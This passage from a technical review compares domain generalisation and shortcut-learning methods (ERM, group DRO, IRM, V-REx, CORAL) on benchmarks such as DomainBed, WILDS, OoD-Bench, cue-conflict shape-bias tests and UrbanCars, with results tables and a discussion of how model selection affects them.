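- Terra Incognita, with pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations.
- DomainNet, with 586,575 images in 345 classes and six styles.

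The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out one domain for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty strength, and train a model with each.
3. Choose one of these models with a fixed selection rule and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
4. Do this for every domain and average the results. Then repeat the whole study twice more with new random choices.

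This took 58,000 trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training domains' data. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains additional models, each without one of the training domains, and measures their accuracy on the missing domain. It keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
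- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and not a valid way to benchmark, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. To limit the advantage, they checked only the final checkpoint of each run.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for model selection, because any such rule depends on an assumption about how test data relate to training data.

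### DomainBed's results

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM, group DRO and three invariance methods. All rows except the last two use settings chosen by validation on the training domains.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
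| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Average | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Average, leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| Average, test-domain validation | 68.7 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average. This is slightly too strong, since CORAL led ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. The choice of network mattered more, as replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by almost four points.

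Group DRO, IRM and V-REx trail ERM mostly because of their results on DomainNet. On the other six datasets, V-REx is level with ERM, and IRM and group DRO are less than one point behind. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that the training loss on DomainNet was still falling after DomainBed's 5,000 steps. When they trained for 15,000 steps and also changed the pretraining, IRM's deficit on DomainNet fell from 7.0 points to 0.2, and group DRO's from 7.6 to 3.0. IRM therefore probably just needed longer training. Group DRO may have a further problem, because DomainNet's domains differ greatly in difficulty and the hardest one can dominate a worst-case objective.

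DomainBed may also have regularised group DRO too weakly. Its random search allowed weight decay of at most 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed L2 penalties of 0.1 to 1.0 for their large gains. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because DomainBed uses the Adam optimiser, which changes the effect of an L2 penalty.

A smaller doubt is whether DomainBed's results can be reproduced. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds generated different settings from those used for the published results.

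### Sketches in PACS

Sketches have no colour and very little texture, so a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognise them mainly by shape. If group DRO or an invariance penalty made networks rely less on texture, it should improve accuracy on sketches. The table gives the accuracies DomainBed reports for sketches under each selection rule.

| Settings chosen by | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
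|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 79.3 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 74.8 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Test-domain validation | 82.7 | 81.1 | 78.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

Group DRO and V-REx are about level with ERM, given standard errors of one to two points for most of these figures. IRM is three to four points below ERM in every row. CORAL leads only under leave-one-domain-out validation.

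This is indirect evidence about texture, because sketches differ from photographs in other ways too. Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, give a more direct test.

### Colored MNIST and the selection rule

DomainBed's average of about 52% on Colored MNIST hides two very different results. When the test domain is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the domain where colour is reversed. Colour is then nearly useless in the pooled data, and even ERM learns shape and scores about 72%. Only the third case, with the reversed domain held out, tests whether a method can resist a misleading shortcut. The accuracies for that case are:

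| Settings chosen by | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Test-domain validation | 28.7 | 36.8 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 31.1 |

IRM and V-REx can produce models that rely mostly on shape, but the first two rules almost never choose them. On validation data from the training domains, colour is a better predictor than shape. Leaving out one of the two training domains does not help, because colour works well in both. (IRM's 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 points.)

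Leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's accuracy to 50% in the two easy cases. With one domain held out, the models train on only one domain, so they learn to rely on colour and fail on the held-out domain. Validation therefore probably selects models that have learned nothing.

### WILDS

Koh and colleagues ran ERM, CORAL, IRM and group DRO, but not V-REx, on the ten *WILDS* datasets. Most of these datasets have many more domains than DomainBed's. One has 323 cameras, for example, and another has 2,586 reviewers. To choose settings, the benchmark uses a validation set that differs from both the training and the test data. For instance, the training, validation and test sets of animal photographs come from separate cameras.

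The scores below are accuracies in per cent unless the table names another measure.

| Dataset | Task | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic changes in cells, new batches | 29.9 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
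| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new regions | 51.2 | 47.9 | – | – |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| FMoW | Land use, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth, new countries (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Amazon | Review ratings, new users, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

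Group DRO beats ERM only on CivilComments, where every test group also appears in training, as Group DRO's objective requires. IRM and CORAL also beat ERM there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which also samples rare groups more often. On the other nine datasets, the only improvement over ERM is CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam.

ERM does well on these datasets but still has room to improve. When Koh and colleagues added data from the test regions to the GlobalWheat training set, ERM's accuracy on those regions rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. A single model can therefore handle both the training and test regions, but none of the methods found one from the training regions alone.

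Koh and colleagues report that validation data from new domains worked as well as or better than data from the training domains. In DomainBed's experiments, leave-one-domain-out validation worked worse than validation on the training domains. This may be because leaving out one of three very different domains, such as cartoons, changes the training problem far more than setting aside a few dozen cameras.

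### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, argue that benchmarks mix two kinds of shift. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour or style, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Diversity shift comes from values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but relate differently to the label. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the first set of values and $\mathcal{T}$ the second, the definitions are

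$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and both assume that each label is equally common in training and test.

Suppose colour mismatches the label in 10% of training digits and 90% of test digits, with half the digits red in each set. For either colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, so the changes sum to 1.6 over the two labels. The correlation shift is then $\frac12\times 1.6 = 0.8$ and the diversity shift is 0. If every test digit were instead blue, a colour absent from training, the correlation shift would be 0 and the diversity shift 1.

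For real images, nobody knows $z$ in advance. Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training or the test set, then estimate the two densities from the network's learned features. On Colored MNIST, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 for reversed colours and a diversity shift of 0.93 for blue digits. These estimates are somewhat low but identify the right kind of shift.

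Neither group DRO nor an invariance penalty protects against diversity shift, because the training environments contain no information about feature values that appear only at test time.

Ye and colleagues tested 16 methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift, including NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts. They used DomainBed's search procedure but a smaller network, usually ResNet-18, and chose the selection rule separately for each dataset.

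| Dataset | Main shift | Settings chosen on | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | Test domain | 29.9 | 32.5 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 30.0 |
| CelebA (modified) | Correlation | Test domain | 87.2 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| NICO | Correlation | Separate domain | 72.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| PACS | Diversity | Training domains | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
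| OfficeHome | Diversity | Training domains | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | Training domains | 42.6 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 38.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | Separate domain | 94.7 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |

Ye and colleagues selected the models for Colored MNIST and CelebA on data from the test domain. They argue that training-domain validation is unsuitable there because high training accuracy often reflects the shortcut. This makes sense, but it means IRM's 60.2% shows only that at least one of 20 random settings gave a model that relied mostly on shape. Someone without test data might not have found that model. In DomainBed, the same methods scored about 10% on the reversed domain when the settings were chosen by training-domain validation.

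Test-domain selection also favours methods whose results vary a lot between settings. IRM and V-REx have a penalty strength that can make a model rely on shape instead of colour, so choosing the best of 20 runs helps them more than it helps ERM. Group DRO has no setting with this effect, since colour is the better predictor in both training environments. Its accuracy of 32.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

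Ye and colleagues conclude that group DRO and V-REx do better than ERM under correlation shift and worse under diversity shift. They score a method +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar and −1 if it is below, so group DRO's gain of 2.6 points on Colored MNIST counts as much as V-REx's 26.4. On PACS, where ERM's error bar is 0.0, CORAL gets +1 for a lead of 0.1 points. The evidence that group DRO and V-REx do better under correlation shift is thin, because their positive scores there come entirely from Colored MNIST.

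Group DRO trails ERM by 5.8 points on Terra Incognita, the largest gap between the two methods on any photographic dataset here, but this gap may not be stable. In DomainBed, group DRO was 2.9 points behind ERM on that dataset with training-domain validation, 3.5 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out validation and 0.6 points behind with test-domain validation.

Results on Camelyon17 depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. Ye and colleagues' five methods all score between 94% and 96%, whereas in the *WILDS* experiments ERM scored 70.3% and group DRO 68.4%. Ye and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of this difference.

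### Why the gaps are so small

The selection rule can hide real differences between methods, as it does on Colored MNIST, and can also make the methods themselves alike. DomainBed's search includes IRM and V-REx penalty weights as low as 0.1, at which both methods behave almost like ERM. Training-domain validation tends to favour weak penalties because strong ones usually reduce accuracy on the training domains.

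A better rule for selecting models would probably not reveal a large advantage over ERM on photographs and drawings. Even when DomainBed validates on the test domain, the methods' accuracies averaged over VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita are close together, at 70.9% for ERM, 70.8% for group DRO, 70.6% for V-REx, 68.7% for IRM and 71.5% for CORAL. The selection rule has a larger effect on ERM itself, whose accuracy on Terra Incognita rises from 46.1% to 53.0% with test-domain validation.

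The datasets may be unsuitable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons, and point out that collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. An invariance penalty can also do little about a change of style if style never predicted the label. This objection applies much less to *WILDS*, which has realistic shifts and many training domains, yet the methods did no better there.

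The remaining explanations are the methods themselves and the environment labels they receive. The shift in CelebA and NICO is mainly the kind that invariance penalties target, yet none of them clearly beats ERM on either dataset. Group DRO barely improves on ERM on this version of CelebA, but it gained a great deal on the original version with attribute groups, so its weakness seems to come mostly from the environment labels. The labels are a less convincing explanation for IRM and V-REx, which were designed for environment labels and have no comparable success on natural images in these benchmarks.

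### Pretraining may leak the answer

Yu and colleagues argue that DomainBed partly measures what a network learned in pretraining. The benchmark's networks are pretrained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs resemble many of the test images. To check this, they compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged.

| Test images | Last layer only | Whole network |
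|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Learning features from the training domains does not help on OfficeHome or on PACS photographs, but it adds 31 points on sketches, the PACS domain least similar to ImageNet. Sketches therefore test generalisation from the training domains better than most of the benchmark does.

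Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses the ImageNet images without their labels. They also recommend testing each model on several new domains at once, because it is harder to tune a model to two test domains than to one. In one experiment on DomainNet, the gain from test-domain selection fell from 0.82 points with one test domain to 0.57 points with two.

The next comparison, under this revised protocol, covered ten methods but not V-REx. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of a training run, had the highest average each time. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet.

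| Network and pretraining | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels (old protocol) | 69.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 65.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised | 71.8 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 73.8 |

Group DRO ranks last of the ten methods on the self-supervised ResNet-50 and eighth on the transformer. These ranks make it look worse than it is. On the transformer, it trails ERM by 2.5 points on DomainNet but is within 0.2 points of it on each of the other four datasets. SWAD's lead over ERM is larger and more consistent, although SWAD does not use domain labels.

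Yu and colleagues support their protocol by showing that its ranking of methods is closer than the old protocol's to the ranking for networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.58 for the self-supervised ResNet-50 and 0.26 for the old protocol. With only ten methods, the correlations have a standard error of about 0.3, so this is weak support, and the last-layer experiment is more convincing.

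### Stronger shifts can reverse the ranking

Most benchmarks test only one strength of each shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of random noise to MNIST digits, trained on clean digits and those with the lowest level of noise, and tested on the rest. They trained 20 models with each method and kept the three that did best at level 4. The table gives the average accuracy of those three at levels 4 and 6.

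| Method | Small network, level 4 | Small network, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 54.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.0 | 29.9 | 82.4 | 30.5 |
| IRM | 78.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 | 56.6 |
| V-REx | 90.1 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 17.4 |

Every method loses much of its accuracy between noise levels 4 and 6. On the small network, group DRO is slightly less accurate than ERM at level 4 and slightly more accurate at level 6. The choice of network affects the ranking even more. V-REx is the most accurate of the four methods on the small network and the least accurate on ResNet-50. An evaluation with one network and one noise level could therefore give a misleading ranking of these methods.

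Li and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions. It adapted well to many new tasks, sometimes reaching near-perfect accuracy on data similar to the adaptation data. But when a new task involved a kind of shift that was rare in the pretraining data, even a mild shift could lower CLIP's accuracy disproportionately compared with that of models trained from scratch. Further training on the shifted data made CLIP considerably more robust.

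### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent comparisons reuse old results. For example, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) both take their PACS figures for ERM, group DRO and IRM from DomainBed's 2021 paper. Their tables therefore add no new evidence about how these three methods compare.

Reusing results can also distort a comparison. On DomainNet, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists 44.0% for ERM, 33.3% for group DRO, 33.9% for IRM and 33.6% for V-REx. The last three figures match DomainBed's, but the ERM figure is 3.1 points higher than DomainBed's. It probably comes from a different training set-up, so the gap of more than ten points between ERM and the other methods does not reflect the methods alone.

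*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects models using test-domain data and reports the familiar pattern that IRM and V-REx do poorly on real datasets, while CORAL fails on Colored MNIST.

In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) studied diversity shift in tabular data rather than images. They removed connected regions from 40 regression datasets and tested models on the missing regions. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. They did not test group DRO or invariance penalties, but the result suggests that the form of a model can matter when test inputs lie outside the training range.

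Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied how to choose among the checkpoints saved during a training run. They trained models with ERM, group DRO, IRM, V-REx and CORAL on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. In 391 of 540 runs, at least two checkpoints had a validation accuracy within half a point of the best. Their rule picks whichever of these has the most reliable probability estimates on the training domains.

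The new selection rule, compared with picking the highest validation accuracy, changed average test accuracy by 0.2 points on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, which is within the margin of error. Individual runs changed more, and 76 of the 540 lost at least one point. On PACS, the new rule lowered ERM's average by 0.7 points and raised V-REx's by 0.5. V-REx therefore gained 1.2 points relative to ERM, four times its lead over ERM on PACS in *OoD-Bench*. Differences of this size between methods are weak evidence that one is better unless they persist under several selection rules.

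Liu and colleagues also proved that no selection rule based only on training domains can always be right. As with the training methods, two possible test domains can require different choices even when the training data are identical.

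## Shape, texture and background benchmarks

A cat in a photograph may be recognisable from either its shape or the texture of its fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks rely on shape or texture, using 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, in 16 classes, in which the two disagree. Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, for example to give a cat the skin of an elephant.

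A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Three other networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17% and 43%.

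Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. These networks still had the correct class among their top five predictions for 70% of the images.

*3DB* (2021) found a similar dependence with computer-rendered objects. It put seven animal-skin textures on eight 3D models. On images that the network had classified correctly with the original texture, the new textures reduced accuracy by 90–95%. Part of this drop may come from the objects looking unfamiliar rather than from the network classifying them by the new texture.

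### What the shape-bias score measures

The shape-bias score depends on how the images are made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) measured a shape bias of 21% for a ResNet-50 on the original cue-conflict images. Blanking out the texture around the object raised it to 66%, and shrinking the masked images to half size raised it to 88%. The network was the same throughout, so the 21% partly reflects how much of each image the texture fills.

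*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture cue also contains colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the cue need not be based on texture. It also questions the figure reported for humans, because participants chose their answers from a set of icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify further problems. Style transfer gives no control over the balance between shape and texture, and some images show one of them so faintly that people cannot recognise it. People's agreement on what they saw, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

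The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score may therefore rise simply because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

Measured shape bias also depends on which classes are allowed as answers. With all classes allowed, the convolutional networks tested by Kim and colleagues classified an average of 4% of cue-conflict images by shape and 21% by texture. With only a few classes allowed, the averages were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with a few.

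REFINED-BIAS, a proposed replacement, has 6,000 images chosen so that people can recognise the cues clearly. It scores shape and texture separately, using the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes. The convolutional networks still did better on texture, identifying 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes. However, the shapes and textures came from different classes, which may not be equally hard.

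Results for newer networks are also mixed. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used unfamiliar shapes and textures to test a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a transformer version of CLIP. All three had a stronger shape bias than their untrained versions. But for most of the models tested, this bias weakened as the shapes grew larger, and for some it became a texture bias. A single shape-bias percentage therefore does not describe a network well. Comparing two training methods on the same images is more informative, because flaws in the images affect both.

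### The group that ordinary photographs leave empty

Group DRO could in principle treat each combination of shape class and texture class as a group. With 16 classes, this gives 256 groups. In ordinary photographs, however, the shape and texture classes nearly always match, so almost all the photographs fall into the 16 matching groups and the other 240 are almost empty.

Group DRO cannot give weight to the empty groups. In the 16 groups that have examples, a rule based on texture works about as well as one based on shape, so minimising the largest group loss does not favour shape.

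Invariance penalties have the same problem if texture predicts the label equally well in every training environment. Clustering ImageNet photographs by texture would create more groups, such as long-haired and short-haired cats, but none would contain a cat with elephant skin.

Rare training examples help more when they contradict the shortcut than when they merely lack it. In *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) gave each of several digits its own colour in 80% of the training images, then tested networks on digits in the colours of other digits. ERM scored 38.7% when the remaining 20% of training images had colours that no digit was usually paired with, which left intact the rule that colour identifies the digit. It scored 97.6% when those images had the usual colours on the wrong digits, which contradicted the rule.

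### Creating images in which shape and texture disagree

The most direct remedy is to train on images whose texture is uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues made such images by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which leaves the shape mostly intact. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, but the 81% shape bias was measured for the network trained only on stylised images.

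*BiasBed* (2022) compares several remedies for texture bias using a ResNet-50. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, in per cent.

| Training method | ImageNet | Cue conflict | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3 | 22.2 | 56.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 55.3 | 54.2 | 70.2 |
| Textures from other training images, with mixed labels | 74.0 | 29.1 | 60.2 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by another network) | 71.9 | 32.3 | 60.4 |
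| InfoDrop (suppresses repetitive image regions) | 72.9 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| SagNet (randomises style inside the network) | 73.9 | 19.7 | 60.4 |

Training on Stylized ImageNet is the only method that produces a large change on cue-conflict images, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 18 points. InfoDrop and SagNet, the two methods that change the network's internal processing, either barely improve the cue-conflict score or lower it. Repeated runs matter on these test sets because ERM's accuracy on images reduced to edges ranged from 18% to 29% between runs.

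Stylisation can also use existing domain labels. Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS and tested it on the sketches. The model scored 65.7% without augmentation. Random colour changes raised this to 71.9%, and adding images stylised with an outside collection of paintings raised it to 78.9%. Taking the styles from the other training domains instead worked about as well, at 79.9%.

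In DomainBed, neither group DRO nor an invariance penalty clearly improved on ERM for these sketches. Domain labels therefore seem more useful here for supplying new textures than for forming groups or environments. The gain from new textures would probably be smaller with a stronger baseline, since DomainBed's larger network reached about 79% with ERM alone.

On cue-conflict images made from the PACS sketches, stylisation raised shape bias from 5% to 29%. But the network's features still contained the texture, since a new last layer trained to name it was 99% accurate, compared with 100% before stylisation. Stylisation probably mainly changed how much the original last layer used texture. This resembles the finding on Waterbirds that ERM learns features for the bird but gives the background too much weight.

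More shape bias does not necessarily make a network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes. An ordinary network followed the shape in 63 of 400 cue-conflict images, while one trained with stylised images did so in 144 and one trained with edge drawings did so in 155. Only training with stylised images considerably improved accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage. They conclude that the variety of styles makes the network more robust and that the shape bias is a by-product.

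### Objects on planted backgrounds

Building a shortcut into a dataset by hand avoids the empty-group problem, because the experimenter decides how many exceptions to include. Ahmed and colleagues cut objects out of photographs from COCO, a large image collection, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one dataset, COCO-on-Colours, most objects of each class appear on that class's own colour. In the other, COCO-on-Places, the backgrounds are photographs of scenes. Each dataset has nine training classes with 800 images per class, and a minority of the images break the usual pairing of class and background.

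The training images were sorted into a majority and a minority using an earlier method, based on the mistakes of a network trained for one epoch. This sorted 98% of the images correctly in COCO-on-Colours and 80% in COCO-on-Places. The two parts served as groups for group DRO and as environments for the invariance penalties, so neither approach was given the true groups.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Usual" means the same mix of backgrounds as in training, and "swapped" means objects appear on backgrounds from other classes.

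| Method | Colours, usual | Colours, swapped | Places, usual | Places, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6 | 1.1 | 81.1 | 29.2 |
| IRMv1 | 91.6 | 2.1 | 80.9 | 28.8 |
| REx | 91.7 | 2.7 | 81.6 | 29.6 |
| Group DRO | 43.1 | 43.2 | 76.1 | 31.8 |
| Reweighting | 42.4 | 49.1 | 81.1 | 30.4 |
| Predictive group invariance | 78.2 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 36.3 |

With coloured backgrounds, ERM almost always predicts the class associated with the colour. Group DRO removes most of this dependence, since it is equally accurate on the usual and swapped backgrounds, but its accuracy on the usual ones falls by more than half. Simple reweighting has a similar trade-off and is somewhat more accurate on the swapped backgrounds. IRMv1 and REx have almost no effect, possibly because the networks fitted both parts of the training data, which leaves the IRMv1 penalty close to zero.

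Ahmed and colleagues propose predictive group invariance, which penalises differences between the average predictions for the majority and minority groups within each class. It gives the best accuracy on swapped backgrounds in both datasets, so a different invariance penalty can help where IRMv1 and REx do not.

The gains are much smaller with scenes, where group DRO is 2.6 points ahead of ERM. Errors in the inferred groups explain part of this. Predictive group invariance reached 42.7% on swapped scenes with the true groups, compared with 36.3% with the inferred groups. There is no corresponding result for group DRO.

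All these figures also depend on choosing settings using validation data with shifted backgrounds. In the coloured-digit experiment, predictive group invariance scored 98.5% on swapped colours when settings were chosen this way, but 58.2% when they were chosen using only ordinary validation data.

### Spawrious

Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in different landscapes. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested a ResNet-50 on the hard versions of two Spawrious tasks. In the one-to-one task, each breed has a usual location, but some training images show it elsewhere. In the many-to-many task, the training images show each breed equally often in two locations, and the test images show it in different ones.

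Group DRO used each combination of breed and location as a group, while IRMv1 used the dataset's two training environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | One-to-one, average | One-to-one, worst group | Many-to-many, average | Many-to-many, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.6 | 55.1 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| IRMv1 | 75.1 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 35.4 |
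| New last layer, group-balanced data | 87.6 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 44.1 |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 25 points in the one-to-one task but by only six in the many-to-many task. This fits the difference in training data, since only the one-to-one task includes a minority of training images outside the usual location. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the absence of such images from the many-to-many task may not explain the whole gap.

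### Two shortcuts at once

Most benchmarks include a single shortcut, while real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test two together. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car appears against an urban or country background, beside an urban or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

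According to the dataset's supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), there are 4,000 training images per class. The combinations therefore have these sizes:

| Background | Second object | Share | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Misleading | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Misleading | 4.75% | 190 |
| Misleading | Misleading | 0.25% | 10 |

Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is not enough here because it mostly reflects images in which both the background and the object are misleading. They also measure how far accuracy falls below its average on the training mixture when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are.

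Alavi compared methods on UrbanCars without tuning each one separately. Group DRO used all eight combinations of car, background and object as groups. IRMv1 used the four combinations of background and object as environments. The columns for misleading cues give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Worst group |
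|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
| Group DRO | 95.0 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5 |
| IRMv1 | 95.4 | −10.9 | −6.1 | −26.5 | 66.7 |
| New last layer, group-balanced data | 94.2 | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2 | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2 |
| Random background and object swaps | 97.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1 |

Group DRO reduces the loss in all three cases and raises worst-group accuracy by 60 points, even though the rarest combination has only ten images per class. Retraining the last layer works even better, so UrbanCars is not evidence that the worst-group objective beats simpler balancing. IRMv1 also helps considerably, though UrbanCars is a more favourable test for it than COCO-on-Colours because the environments come from the true shortcut labels.

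The best method creates new training images by randomly replacing the background and the second object. This is possible because the dataset's makers assembled each picture from separate parts, which are not available for ordinary photographs.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues describe a "Whac-A-Mole" problem, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut amplifies reliance on another. In the UrbanCars comparison, group DRO with labels for both shortcuts did not have this problem. IRMv1 lost 2.6 points more than ERM when the background was misleading, but the standard deviation of its result across runs was 4.1 points.

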